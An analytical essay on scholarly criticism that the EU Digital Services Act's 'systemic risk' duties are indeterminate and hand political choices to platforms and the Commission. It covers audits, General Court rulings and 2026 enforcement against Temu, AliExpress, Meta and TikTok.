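# The indeterminacy critique of "systemic risk" in the EU Digital Services Act

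## What the Digital Services Act requires, and what it leaves undefined

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to identify and reduce "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health, among other things. It defines neither "systemic" nor most of the values at stake. Legal scholars such as Rachel Griffin, in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (2025), and Andrea Palumbo, in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argue that such open wording leaves political choices to the companies and to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which supervises them.

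Critics argue that the DSA's use of "systemic risk" is indeterminate, which is worse than ordinary vagueness. A legal text is indeterminate when it allows several incompatible readings and gives no standard for choosing between them. Whether the DSA has that defect depends on its wording, which is much looser in some places than in others.

### The companies and the yearly cycle

The systemic risk rules apply to any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, a person who merely views something on a platform counts as active. The Commission designates each service by formal decision, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. Here, "very large platform" refers to all of these services, including search engines.

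On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) contained 25 platforms and three search engines. They range from YouTube, with about 417 million monthly users, to the pornography site XNXX, which is close to the threshold with 45 million. The services, which include Wikipedia, Google Maps, LinkedIn, Temu and Pornhub, have little in common apart from their large audiences. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine, and the gaming service Roblox and the discussion site Reddit as platforms. The three have until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

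Each year's cycle starts with a risk assessment under Article 34. The company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risk that stems from the design or functioning of its service, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. It must consider each risk's severity and probability. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, suggest considering how many people a harm could reach, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The company must also carry out an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks.

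Article 35 then requires the company to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures, tailored to the risks it has itself identified. On its face, the text imposes no duty to mitigate a risk that the company has overlooked or excluded by its definitions, so a regulator who disagrees must first challenge the assessment.

The company must then pay for an independent audit under Article 37 at least once a year. The auditor may not sell the company other services on the same matters in the twelve months before or after the audit, and may not audit it for more than ten years running. The fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must add recommendations to either of the last two. The company then has a month to set out how it will carry them out, or why it will not.

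The Commission and the national regulator receive the risk assessment as soon as the company completes it, but the company need not publish it until three months after receiving the audit report. For the services that the Commission designated in April 2023, the first assessments were due around the end of that August. Magdalena Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* describes a March 2025 workshop where researchers discussed the results, using reports published in November 2024. Companies may also cut confidential or sensitive passages from the public version if they send the Commission the full text and their reasons for the cuts.

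Only the Commission enforces these duties. It can demand data, inspect premises and require a company to explain its algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, and it may eventually fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This type of arrangement, in which companies manage the risks they cause and the regulator supervises how they do it, is called meta-regulation.

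### Four risk areas, unevenly defined

Article 34(1) lists the areas that every assessment must cover:

- (a) the dissemination of illegal content;
- (b) negative effects on fundamental rights;
- (c) negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security;
- (d) negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

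Griffin quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec's summary of the list, that platforms should do something about risks to "everything we cherish". This fairly describes the list's breadth, but other law already settles much of what some of its terms mean.

Illegal content is the most clearly defined category of systemic risk. Article 3 defines it as information that breaks EU law, or any member state law that complies with EU law. A company that wants to know whether a post is criminal hate speech, or whether a handbag on sale is counterfeit, can find the answer in other statutes, though it may differ from one country to the next.

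Fundamental rights require more interpretation. Article 34 refers to specific provisions of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, among them human dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and consumer protection, and Griffin accepts that companies can at least draw on a large body of European and international case law. But that case law is an imperfect guide, because courts mostly decide after the event whether a particular measure infringed a particular right. Companies assessing risk have to estimate in advance how a recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees, might affect the rights of millions of people at once. Participants in the workshop that Jóźwiak describes thought that the EU's Court of Justice might have to depart from its usual case-by-case method before it could give guidance on such estimates.

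For public health and the protection of minors, much of the difficulty lies in the facts. Few people dispute that compulsive use among children is bad. Researchers do dispute how far platforms cause it or other harm to children's mental health, and Griffin notes that the disagreement extends to basic questions of prevalence and causation. Better research could narrow that gap, at least in principle. ("Well-being" is a looser notion, and Article 34 offers no test of when harm to it becomes "serious".)

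More research would not settle what "civic discourse" means. The phrase is not an established legal term, the DSA does not define it, and, as Griffin points out, there is no consensus on what good or bad civic discourse is. The recitals on the other risk areas offer examples, but Recital 82, which covers civic discourse, is a single sentence that restates the category almost word for word.

If a social network shows all its users less political content, fewer people will see abuse and false rumours, but fewer will also see campaign news or criticism of the government. One assessor could record the change as a mitigation measure that protects civic discourse, and another as a risk to it. Article 34 does not settle which is right, so "civic discourse" is indeterminate in the strict sense. "Electoral processes" and "public security", in the same clause, are less indeterminate, because elections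 run on detailed national rules and public security is a long-standing term of EU law. But neither body of law defines what counts as a "negative effect" of a platform.

### The word "systemic"

Article 3 defines twenty-four terms, including "turnover", but not "systemic risk". In *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA*, Sally Broughton Micova and Andrea Calef (2023) reviewed a sample of the policy papers that led up to the law, starting in February 2020, and found that the term first appears in the Commission's proposal of December 2020. They reconstruct two ideas behind it. One is scale, meaning that the service reaches a great many people and has become something like a public space. The other is harm to systems on which a society depends, such as democratic elections or public health.

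A risk can be systemic in one sense but not in another. A harassment campaign that drives a dozen local politicians out of public life has few direct victims but damages a democratic system, whereas a design feature that makes a hundred million people lose a little sleep affects many people but does little damage to such a system. The Act does not settle whether either or both of these cases are systemic.

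Broughton Micova and Calef were mainly interested in finance, from which the DSA seems to have borrowed the term "systemic risk". In finance, it refers to the danger that connected institutions, including otherwise healthy ones, will fail one after another and bring down the wider economy. If Bank A has lent to Bank B and B defaults, A's capital shrinks relative to its debts, and it is less able to absorb further losses. If A instead withdraws its money early to avoid a loss, B runs short of cash. Banks that have no dealings with each other can also fail together if they hold the same mortgages or government bonds.

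Little of this carries over to the DSA. The policy papers do not discuss what would happen if a very large platform itself collapsed, although the outage of nearly six hours that hit Facebook and Meta's other services in October 2021 suggests the question is worth asking. The DSA mostly deals with what platforms do to society while they are working normally. Griffin similarly observes that it generally deals with ongoing, diffuse and often indirect effects, whereas a classic risk is an event that may or may not happen.

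Broughton Micova and Calef found remarkably few attempts in the financial literature to define "the system" directly, so the DSA is not alone in leaving that term open. But finance does have a calculable benchmark for failure. They conclude that for many of the DSA's risk areas, the EU has no agreed idea of a good condition and no clear idea of failure, so a company has no fixed point from which to measure a "negative effect". Their report was published by CERRE, a think tank, with support from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as the British and French media regulators, and critics of industry agree with it on this point.

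### Conflicts between values, and open lists

Definitions would not resolve every difficulty, because the listed values can conflict. Article 35 mentions age verification as a way to protect children, but age checks usually involve collecting personal data, often from adults too, and data protection is one of the fundamental rights in Article 34. The DSA does not rank child protection and data protection. It requires "particular consideration" of how mitigation measures affect fundamental rights, and the recitals single out freedom of expression. This gives some guidance, but privacy and the rights of the child are also fundamental rights, and a duty to consider them all does not determine which should prevail.

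The Act's more detailed lists do not make up for the missing definition of "systemic risk". Article 34(2) names factors that a company must examine, such as its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and handling of data, but introduces them with "in particular", so the list is not exhaustive. Article 35(1) sets out eleven types of mitigation measure that a company "may" take, beginning with changes to the "design, features or functioning" of the service, which could cover almost anything. Read literally, even the four risk areas are a minimum, since assessments "shall include" them. Griffin argues that the extra detail widens the range of possible readings, because it brings interface design and internal procedures into scope. That seems right, though the lists do rule out reading the duty as only about taking down illegal posts. Recital 84 counts against that reading too,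 because it states that companies should also focus on information that is lawful but contributes to the risks.

Disinformation shows how much the Act leaves open to interpretation. Articles 34 and 35 never mention it, and the recitals mention it only as an example. Yet there is now a strong consensus that it is among the main systemic risks. Griffin's companion article, *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, attributes that consensus more to years of work by politicians, journalists, academics and campaigners than to the legislative text.

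### Why legislators may have wanted open wording

This all looks deliberate. Broughton Micova and Calef call the Commission's use of the term "evidently intentional", and there are decent reasons why a legislature might prefer it.

One advantage of ambiguity is that it makes agreement easier. Griffin describes "risk" in laws of this kind as a common language that people with different goals can share, and remarks that its ambiguity is part of its usefulness. She is writing about regulation in general, but the same ambiguity probably helps to get a law passed. Politicians worried about counterfeit toys, election interference or platforms silencing lawful speech can all vote for a duty to manage systemic risks, whereas a precise definition of harmful civic discourse would have forced them to resolve their disagreements. Such a definition would also have been dangerous, because it would have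 put into statute which kinds of lawful debate are bad for society.

The other reason is to leave room to adapt to new technology. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its four risk areas now apply to ChatGPT without amendment. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), through which national regulators advise the Commission, also values the framework's flexibility in identifying features that may harm minors as technology changes. According to Jóźwiak, many of the researchers and campaigners at the 2025 workshop also favoured a broad reading, even though the concept "remains elusive and poorly defined".

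The participants also had a practical interest in how "systemic risk" is defined. Article 40 lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks, so a narrow definition would limit what they can request. Some participants therefore suggested keeping the term broad for data access while tying risk assessments to narrower benchmarks.

### The instruments meant to fill the gaps

The DSA leaves much of the missing detail to later documents. Under Article 35(3), the Commission may issue guidelines on particular risks, after a public consultation, to present best practices and recommend measures. The first guidelines dealt with disinformation and interference in elections. The Commission issued separate guidelines on the protection of minors on 14 July 2025 under Article 28, which also binds smaller platforms.

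Article 45 provides for voluntary codes of conduct. With input from regulators and civil society, companies commit to specific measures and report on the results. The Code of Practice on Disinformation became an official DSA code in February 2025. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that a code on hate speech has the same status. A company that signs a code also submits to an audit of its commitments.

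The European Board for Digital Services, in cooperation with the Commission, must publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for mitigating them. It issued the first in November 2025 and the second on 1 July 2026. The second describes what companies have done without calling any practice "best" or even "good", and includes a disclaimer that it is not guidance on compliance. For audits, Article 37(7) allows the Commission to set binding rules on procedure and method, and Article 44 directs it to promote voluntary standards from European and international standards bodies.

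## The argument that vague duties hand political choices to companies and the Commission

Guidelines and codes of conduct cover only some of the risks in Article 34, so companies, auditors and Commission officials work out much of its meaning as they apply it. Griffin objects to this, expecting those with the most money and influence to settle the meaning in their own favour. Palumbo argues that the EU treaties reserve some of these choices for the legislature, so companies and the Commission should not make them, even if they make them well.

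### Real harms, contestable risks

Griffin calls risks "socially constructed" because she thinks companies have no neutral method for deciding which harms to treat as risks, how to measure them or how to respond. She does not mean that the harms are imaginary, since some children do become depressed and some users do harass others.

Griffin (2024), in *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?*, uses a distinction from Brian Wynne, a scholar of science and technology. "Simple" realists assume that risks exist independently of the institutions that manage them, and that these institutions need only study them properly. "Reflexive" realists accept that hazards exist, but think that every way of identifying and measuring them involves political decisions. Griffin thinks that the DSA mostly relies on simple realism. Recital 90, for example, advises companies to consult "the groups most affected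 by the risks", but a company must decide what the risks are before it can pick those groups, so outsiders are consulted only after the most important decision has been made.

Her main example is children's mental health, an early enforcement priority for the Commission. Some people blame harmful content, but they disagree about what counts as harmful. Feminist critics point to posts that promote exclusionary beauty standards, while homophobic campaigners object to information about LGBT identities. If content is the problem, the natural mitigation measure is to find and remove such posts or hide them from children. Others blame "addictive" features and recommender systems, which calls for changes to the product itself. Still others think overzealous efforts to shelter children threaten free expression, so they see mass removal of posts as a risk in itself and want platforms to show restraint.

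A company could build its assessment around any of these views and truthfully report that it had assessed the risk to minors. Even if research established which cause matters most, it could not determine how much lawful speech is worth giving up for a given gain in safety, and Article 34 does not specify this either.

Griffin accepts that all risk regulation involves political choices, even for pollution and chemicals. But people broadly agree on the nature of the harm in those fields, such as cancer, whereas they do not for civic discourse. By the same reasoning, her argument is weaker for illegal content.

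### What the language of risk leaves out

Drawing on older research into finance, the environment and corporate due diligence, Griffin argues that calling a political problem a "risk" changes how people deal with it, partly by putting business models beyond question. In a risk assessment, a company considers how to do less harm while carrying on its business, and no very large platform is likely to conclude that it should close down. Many people think that advertising based on personal data is harmful in itself, because it erodes privacy and rewards sensational content. Article 34(2) requires companies to examine their advertising systems and leaves them free to reach that conclusion, but Griffin argues that a company examining itself will not do so.

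Because each company assesses only its own service, companies also overlook harms that arise from their combined decisions. Most major platforms ban sexually explicit content. Any one of them might reasonably decide that the ban's benefit to child safety outweighs its harm to free expression. But none has to consider what happens to sex workers, or to adults generally, when every large platform has the same ban.

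Risk management also favours experts. Challenging a company's assessment is easier with data, metrics or expertise in human rights law, and groups that cannot afford these have less say. Griffin's 2024 essay cites the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen's observation that regulators often praise civil society but describe it as a source of "evidence" rather than of different political views.

Finally, the language of risk hides conflicts between people's interests. Article 34 refers to "public health" and "public security" as if everyone had the same interests. But a mitigation measure that hides disinformation may also hide independent news, which harms some publishers and readers, and Griffin sees no apolitical way to decide whether that trade-off is justified.

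### How companies come to set the standard

Capture occurs when companies shape the meaning of the rules that regulate them to serve their own interests. Griffin sees it starting when a company has to select a few risks from an almost unlimited number. The company must then decide how to measure and address them. Costs vary widely, so where the law allows several options, the company has an obvious reason to choose a cheap one. It can also relabel what it already does. For example, platforms could present their "brand safety" tools, which suppress content that advertisers dislike, as measures to protect children.

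This can happen without bad faith. Compliance staff rely on data their employer collected for commercial purposes and on help from engineers whose managers care about revenue. Rewording a content policy is also much easier than rebuilding moderation software. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* adds that the share prices of several very large platforms jumped when they laid off safety and moderation staff in 2023.

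The result may be "cosmetic compliance", in which a company follows procedures that impress outsiders but change little. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, calls a related habit secondary risk management, in which organisations worry less about the original danger than about what will happen to them if others judge their risk management inadequate. Research on other industries suggests that cosmetic compliance is more common where rules are vague, guidance comes from many sources and outsiders cannot see internal decisions. The DSA has all three features. Commentators cited in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* saw early signs of cosmetic compliance in the first risk reports, which tended to blame outside "bad actors" and describe safety measures that already existed. Griffin thought it too early to say how far this would go.

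Companies' choices can then become the standard for regulators, auditors and researchers, who depend on the companies' reports, databases and tools and so tend to adopt their metrics. The sociolegal scholars Lauren Edelman and Ari Ezra Waldman call this "legal endogeneity", meaning that regulated companies influence the interpretation of the law that officials later apply to them. The threat of litigation adds to this influence. A company can appeal against a fine, so the Commission may prefer a safe reading of Article 34 to an ambitious one that it would have to defend against well-funded lawyers.

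Griffin acknowledges that companies have commercial reasons to reduce some risks, since fraud, spam and harassment drive away users and advertisers. Her argument implies that companies will act, but mostly in ways that already suit their business, and that they will resist changes that threaten it.

### The auditors' incentives

Independent audits are supposed to guard against this, but an auditor may come to depend financially on the platform that pays it. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) discuss this danger as "audit capture" in *Beyond the Checkbox*. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) wrote about the risk of capture in *Taming the Few* while the DSA was still a proposal. Griffin adds that auditors fear liability. The Commission may later contradict their judgement on whether a company chose the right measures, so it is safer for them to check that the company followed a process.

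The first audits, published in late 2024, largely fit that description. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen, seventeen of which were by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. On Articles 34 and 35, the auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented their procedures and linked each risk to a measure. Three auditors, for example, advised clients to write clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. None of the three said that a particular feature should have had one, which would have required them to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

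According to Compact, every 2024 audit report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. Yet on the systemic risk duties, Albert found negative conclusions for only one company, X. Auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties of four other services because they declined to judge matters that the Commission was investigating. Auditors were thus willing to fail clients on some duties but rarely did so where the wording was most open, much as one would expect from Griffin's argument.

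*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) shows how a company's own interpretation of the Act can become the standard for its audit. EY's agreement with Meta stated that EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation", and its audit report left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For instance, the Act requires Facebook to handle users' complaints about moderation "without undue delay", which Meta defined as 72 hours. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) quotes Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, who warned that companies could supply the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". When the Commission consulted on its audit rules, large audit firms had complained that leaving the criteria to auditors could undermine the auditors' independence.

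Holznagel blames the auditors more than the law. On this view, auditors can use the vague wording as an excuse to defer to their clients, but it does not force them to. The Commission's rules require auditors to examine whether a company has diligently identified its risks and whether its measures meet the standard in Article 35, which they cannot do without interpreting the Act. Holznagel thinks disagreement between auditors would be useful, much as differing judgments by lower courts are.

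X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not defer to the company's judgment. Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread. X counted this policy only as a mitigation measure, but FTI expected X to consider whether it also created risks. According to Albert, X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation. In the 2025 audit report on X's website, the auditor describes risk assessment as "inherently judgmental", which is close to Griffin's view.

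One change of auditor does not prove capture. The DSA does not require companies to keep the same firm, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence. But other auditors will have noticed that the only firm to fail a client on its systemic risk duties then lost that client.

### Why more state control is no simple cure

Griffin sees the appeal of a stronger regulator, the usual remedy for capture, but doubts that it works as well for platforms as for chemicals or banks, because people use platforms to follow the news, argue about politics and organise protests. A public authority could overreach by using a vague duty to obtain restrictions, above all on lawful speech, that no legislature has enacted.

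Legislatures can also pass repressive speech laws, but they do so in public, and people can challenge them in court. Much of the Commission's influence is harder to see. By April 2025 it had opened ten formal proceedings but sent 66 requests for information to 23 of the 25 designated services, according to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*. The requests are confidential, though press releases name the topics. At the start of the Gaza war, Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, publicly urged leading platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society groups objected that this encouraged companies to suppress politically unwelcome speech, and some of Breton's staff reportedly agreed.

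State and corporate interests can coincide, so the two do not necessarily keep each other in check. A government that wants to control political speech and a company that wants cheap compliance can both define risk as bad posts by bad users. The company then adjusts its moderation software without changing its business model, and the government gets the removals it wants. Stricter automated filters also delete more of users' legitimate posts, and Griffin notes that these mistakes disproportionately affect marginalised groups.

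The same applies to children's mental health, where framing the problem as "harmful content" suits both sides best. Griffin points out that several very large platforms have launched a shared tool for identifying posts that might harm children, such as those encouraging self-harm, which they would generally have no legal duty to remove. But one of the Commission's first cases is evidence against this, because it was about design. It concerned the TikTok Lite app's reward features, which TikTok agreed not to offer in the EU.

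Although "systemic risk" is open to different readings, Griffin considers the results fairly predictable, because power determines which reading prevails. She expects modest adjustments, a focus on users' content and little change to how platforms make money. These predictions are empirically testable, and she describes her conclusions about who will shape the rules as preliminary hypotheses.

### Palumbo's constitutional argument

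Palumbo's objection in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (2025) concerns who is entitled to choose, so it would stand even if companies and officials managed risks wisely. In EU law, political discretion is the freedom to weigh conflicting interests on contested questions, and the treaties reserve it for the legislature. Palumbo works out the limits of this discretion from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

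The oldest case is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had delegated some of its powers to private bodies. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the recipient's choices would then replace the institution's.

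In the *Short Selling* case of 2014, the United Kingdom challenged an EU financial agency's power to restrict certain trades in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the legislation set conditions for its use that judges could review. The EU can therefore delegate difficult and even controversial decisions if the law sets a standard for checking them.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly limits the powers that a law can delegate to the Commission. A law may let the Commission supplement or amend its "non-essential" elements, but the legislature must decide the essential ones itself. The Court treats an element as essential if deciding it requires political choices between conflicting interests.

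In Case C-355/10, decided in 2012, the Court applied this test to fundamental rights. The European Parliament had challenged a Council decision that allowed border guards to seize ships, apprehend people at sea and take them elsewhere. The Court annulled the decision because these powers interfered with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to lay down the rules, whether or not the guards would ever use the powers.

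Palumbo's main example for the DSA is disinformation. Suppose a misleading but lawful claim about immigration spreads quickly before an election. The platform could label it, demote it so fewer people see it, or leave it alone. Researchers still disagree about how common disinformation is, whether it changes political views and whether fact-checking works. Even people who agreed on these questions might choose differently, because some care more about open debate and others about accuracy.

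On Palumbo's account, weighing civic discourse against free expression in this way is a political choice. It means balancing conflicting interests on a question where opinions diverge, and judges have no objective criteria for reviewing the result because EU law does not define civic discourse. The choice is also central to the Act's aims and can restrict a fundamental right. When a platform removes an illegal post, it applies a limit on free speech that a legislature has already set, but when it demotes a lawful post to reduce a systemic risk, the company sets the limit itself, or the Commission does by telling the company what it expects.

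Closer supervision would not solve this problem, because the Commission is part of the executive and is not allowed to exercise political discretion either. Palumbo concludes that the delegation is incompatible with the Treaties.

Article 35 both calls for mitigation measures and limits them, so one could object that the legislature did make the political choice. Palumbo replies that limits such as reasonableness and proportionality are too flexible to guide anyone. Whether a restriction is proportionate depends on how grave the risk is, and the company assesses the gravity itself. It can justify demoting posts by rating disinformation as a serious threat to democracy, or justify doing nothing by rating the threat as minor.

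This reply is persuasive for civic discourse but less so for risks that other law defines more closely. It is also difficult to treat companies as recipients of delegated power, because platforms could already demote lawful posts under their own terms of service and did so long before the DSA. The argument is therefore strongest where a company restricts speech because of its legal duty or pressure from the Commission, though outsiders will often struggle to tell whether that was the reason.

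Palumbo acknowledges other uncertainties. The Court of Justice has not said how serious an interference must be before the legislature has to authorise it, and demoting a post is much less serious than detaining someone at sea, although the effects of moderation add up across millions of users. No EU court has confirmed that Article 35 can require companies to restrict lawful content, and Husovec reads it more narrowly. Above all, the Court has never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation, so Palumbo's conclusion rests on an analogy with cases about other kinds of power.

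## The replies, and what enforcement has shown so far

Palumbo's conclusion depends on how much Article 35 allows the Commission to demand. Husovec, who summed up the risk areas as "everything we cherish", thinks it allows less than critics fear. He grants that the text is very vague and that the Commission could abuse it. But he argues that the EU's constitutional rules firmly limit what the Commission can demand, and that it cannot order new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful speech.

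### A limit on what the Commission can demand

Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, only a law can limit a fundamental right. As Husovec reads the DSA, parliaments decide which content is illegal and regulators carry out those decisions. If the Commission told a platform to suppress a lawful opinion, the order would be invalid even if it were proportionate, because it would have no legal basis. It would also encroach on the powers of the member states, which did not use the DSA to give the EU a general power over what people may say.

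Suppose false but lawful claims about a vaccine spread widely on a video platform. The platform must assess the effect on public health under Article 34. Husovec argues that under Article 35 the Commission may demand only measures that apply regardless of what a post says, such as more user control over recommendations, or a "circuit breaker" that slows any post spreading unusually fast. It may not demand that the platform demote vaccine sceptics. On his account, the Commission can go much further against illegal content, for example by setting removal targets. If neutral measures fail, Husovec wants the Commission to take its evidence to the legislature.

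This answers much of Palumbo's objection, but it restrains only the Commission. Husovec accepts that companies can use their own terms and conditions to restrict more than the Commission could require, so a cautious company may still demote the vaccine sceptics. It is also hard to decide which measures are neutral. Husovec counts fact-checking as neutral while conceding that it inevitably restricts someone's expression, and a fact-checker has to choose which claims to check.

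### Standards that develop through repetition

Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, defends the framework on different grounds. He thinks something like it is necessary because the older remedy, individual complaints, misses too much. A user can contest the removal of a post but not the design of a recommender system, and people who do not use a platform cannot complain at all, even if the platform damages their elections.

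Eder agrees with the critics that nobody has a ready-made standard for these harms. He argues that a regulator can measure and cap a factory's carbon emissions, but no one can measure a platform's damage to public debate in the same way. A government that set the standard could also bias the debate that decides whether it stays in power. He therefore wants the Commission to oversee procedure rather than substance.

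He calls that procedure a "virtuous loop". A company assesses its risks, auditors and regulators review the assessment, civil society groups criticise it, and the company has to account for their criticism in the next round. Over several rounds, the duties become more specific without either the company or the Commission dictating what they require. Eder also suggests social media councils, which would turn competing views into proposals that a company could carry out.

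Eder proposed his loop before companies had published any reports, and it has been slow to start. Outsiders first saw the 2023 assessments in November 2024, when companies were already on the next round. The reports also left out much of what a critic would need. The digital rights group EFF found that TikTok's first report listed labels for unverified election content but did not include how many videos received one or whether users behaved differently as a result. EFF still wants something close to Eder's loop, with benchmarks that civil society experts help write. Griffin's worry about unequal resources applies to both proposals, because both need someone to pay for the critics' time.

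### What the General Court has decided

EU judges have not yet tested either defence. In 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, gave two rulings that touch on systemic risk, but both arose from companies contesting their designation as very large platforms.

The fashion retailer Zalando lost its court challenge on 3 September 2025. According to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*, the judges rejected its arguments that the designation rules breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality. The ruling supports the Commission on which services fall under the duties, but it does not clarify what the duties require. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, notes that it contains very little on systemic risk beyond a finding that the Commission can designate a service without showing that it actually creates such risks.

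Amazon argued that marketplaces, unlike banks, do not form an interconnected "system" and so cannot cause systemic risks. The General Court rejected its challenge on 19 November 2025 in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, replying that the Act is concerned with risks "to society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Amazon had also denied that its store posed risks to democratic processes, but the court pointed out that its advertising terms expressly banned political content, which suggested that advertisers might otherwise use the store for it.

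The ruling resolves part of the ambiguity in the word "systemic", in favour of scale. On that reading, a small loss of sleep for a hundred million people would count as systemic. It is less clear whether a harassment campaign against a dozen local politicians would, even though it could affect everyone they represented.

Scholars disagree about how much else the judges settled. Palumbo infers from their wording that the four risk areas are a complete list. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the judges may only have been naming the risks relevant to the case. The areas are so broad that the answer may not matter much. Stanescu also thinks the comparison with finance still holds as a description of how the EU supervises platforms, with stricter duties for the largest firms and intervention before harm occurs.

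The indeterminacy critique barely came up. A German trade association that supported Amazon complained that Articles 34 to 37 "remain vague". The General Court answered that the association had produced no evidence that this imprecision stopped the rules from helping consumers. That answer does not address whether a legislature may leave political choices to others. Amazon did not dispute that a law provided for its duties, so the judges did not have to decide whether such open wording can justify restrictions, let alone restrictions on users' speech. They did defer heavily to political choices, but these were the legislature's own. Zalando said it would appeal, and SpaceDaily reported that Amazon said the same.

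### Can companies define risks as they like?

TikTok's first report gives Griffin's prediction some support. It devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse, but EFF points out that it concentrated on misinformation and did not mention coordinated fake activity or manipulation of the recommender system. In late 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the results of a presidential election after allegations that TikTok had amplified an ultranationalist candidate. The Commission then opened an investigation into the risks that the report had left out.

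On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. When a testing organisation bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child. Temu had also not examined how its recommender systems and paid influencers might spread such goods. The Commission gave it until 28 August to submit a plan to correct the assessment.

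On 20 July, the Commission imposed a larger fine of €550 million on AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers risk mitigation as well as risk assessment, again in relation to illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, which had generated billions of views in the EU on Facebook and Instagram. It criticises Meta for not properly assessing familiar tactics, such as AI-generated videos in which public figures appear to endorse an investment (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. Among other things, the Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities.

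So companies cannot define these risks as they like, but in all three cases the standard comes from other law. A charger passes or fails a safety test whatever Temu writes in its report, and fraud is a crime whether or not Meta treats it as a priority. The Temu decision does establish that a company needs evidence about its own service, and that requirement could apply in every risk area. But for civic discourse, no number of studies of a platform would give the Commission a standard equivalent to the safety limit for a charger.

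### TikTok's feed and the business model

Griffin also predicted a focus on users' content and little change to how platforms make money. The Commission's 2026 cases on product design are the best evidence against this prediction. In February, it issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). In July, it made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

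The findings of 6 November on TikTok's "For You" feed went further. The feed recommends more of whatever a user watches or likes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how this can lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and harm their mental health. Martin (2026) writes in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that an official told reporters the investigation was "addressing a business model" built on engagement.

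Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless individually but damaging when users see hundreds of them. They concluded that TikTok's remedies do not work. For instance, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button eventually stops working. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment, and it can still challenge the evidence before any final decision.

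That change would alter the core of TikTok's product, so requiring it would go further than the modest adjustment Griffin expected. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, as Meta had with scams, and the Commission used those findings against both companies. This gives the yearly reports some force, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to admit less in them.

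The case also shows the Commission deciding what makes a feed harmful. A football fan may watch a thousand clips of goals in a week without anyone calling it a rabbit hole. Officials singled out sadness and body image because they judged that repeated videos on those subjects harm people. Psychiatrists can inform that judgement without settling how much of a lawful subject is too much, and some teenagers presumably find comfort in other people's videos about depression. The remedy fits Husovec's limit better than the Commission's account of the harm does, because a feed built on users' stated preferences would treat football and sadness alike.

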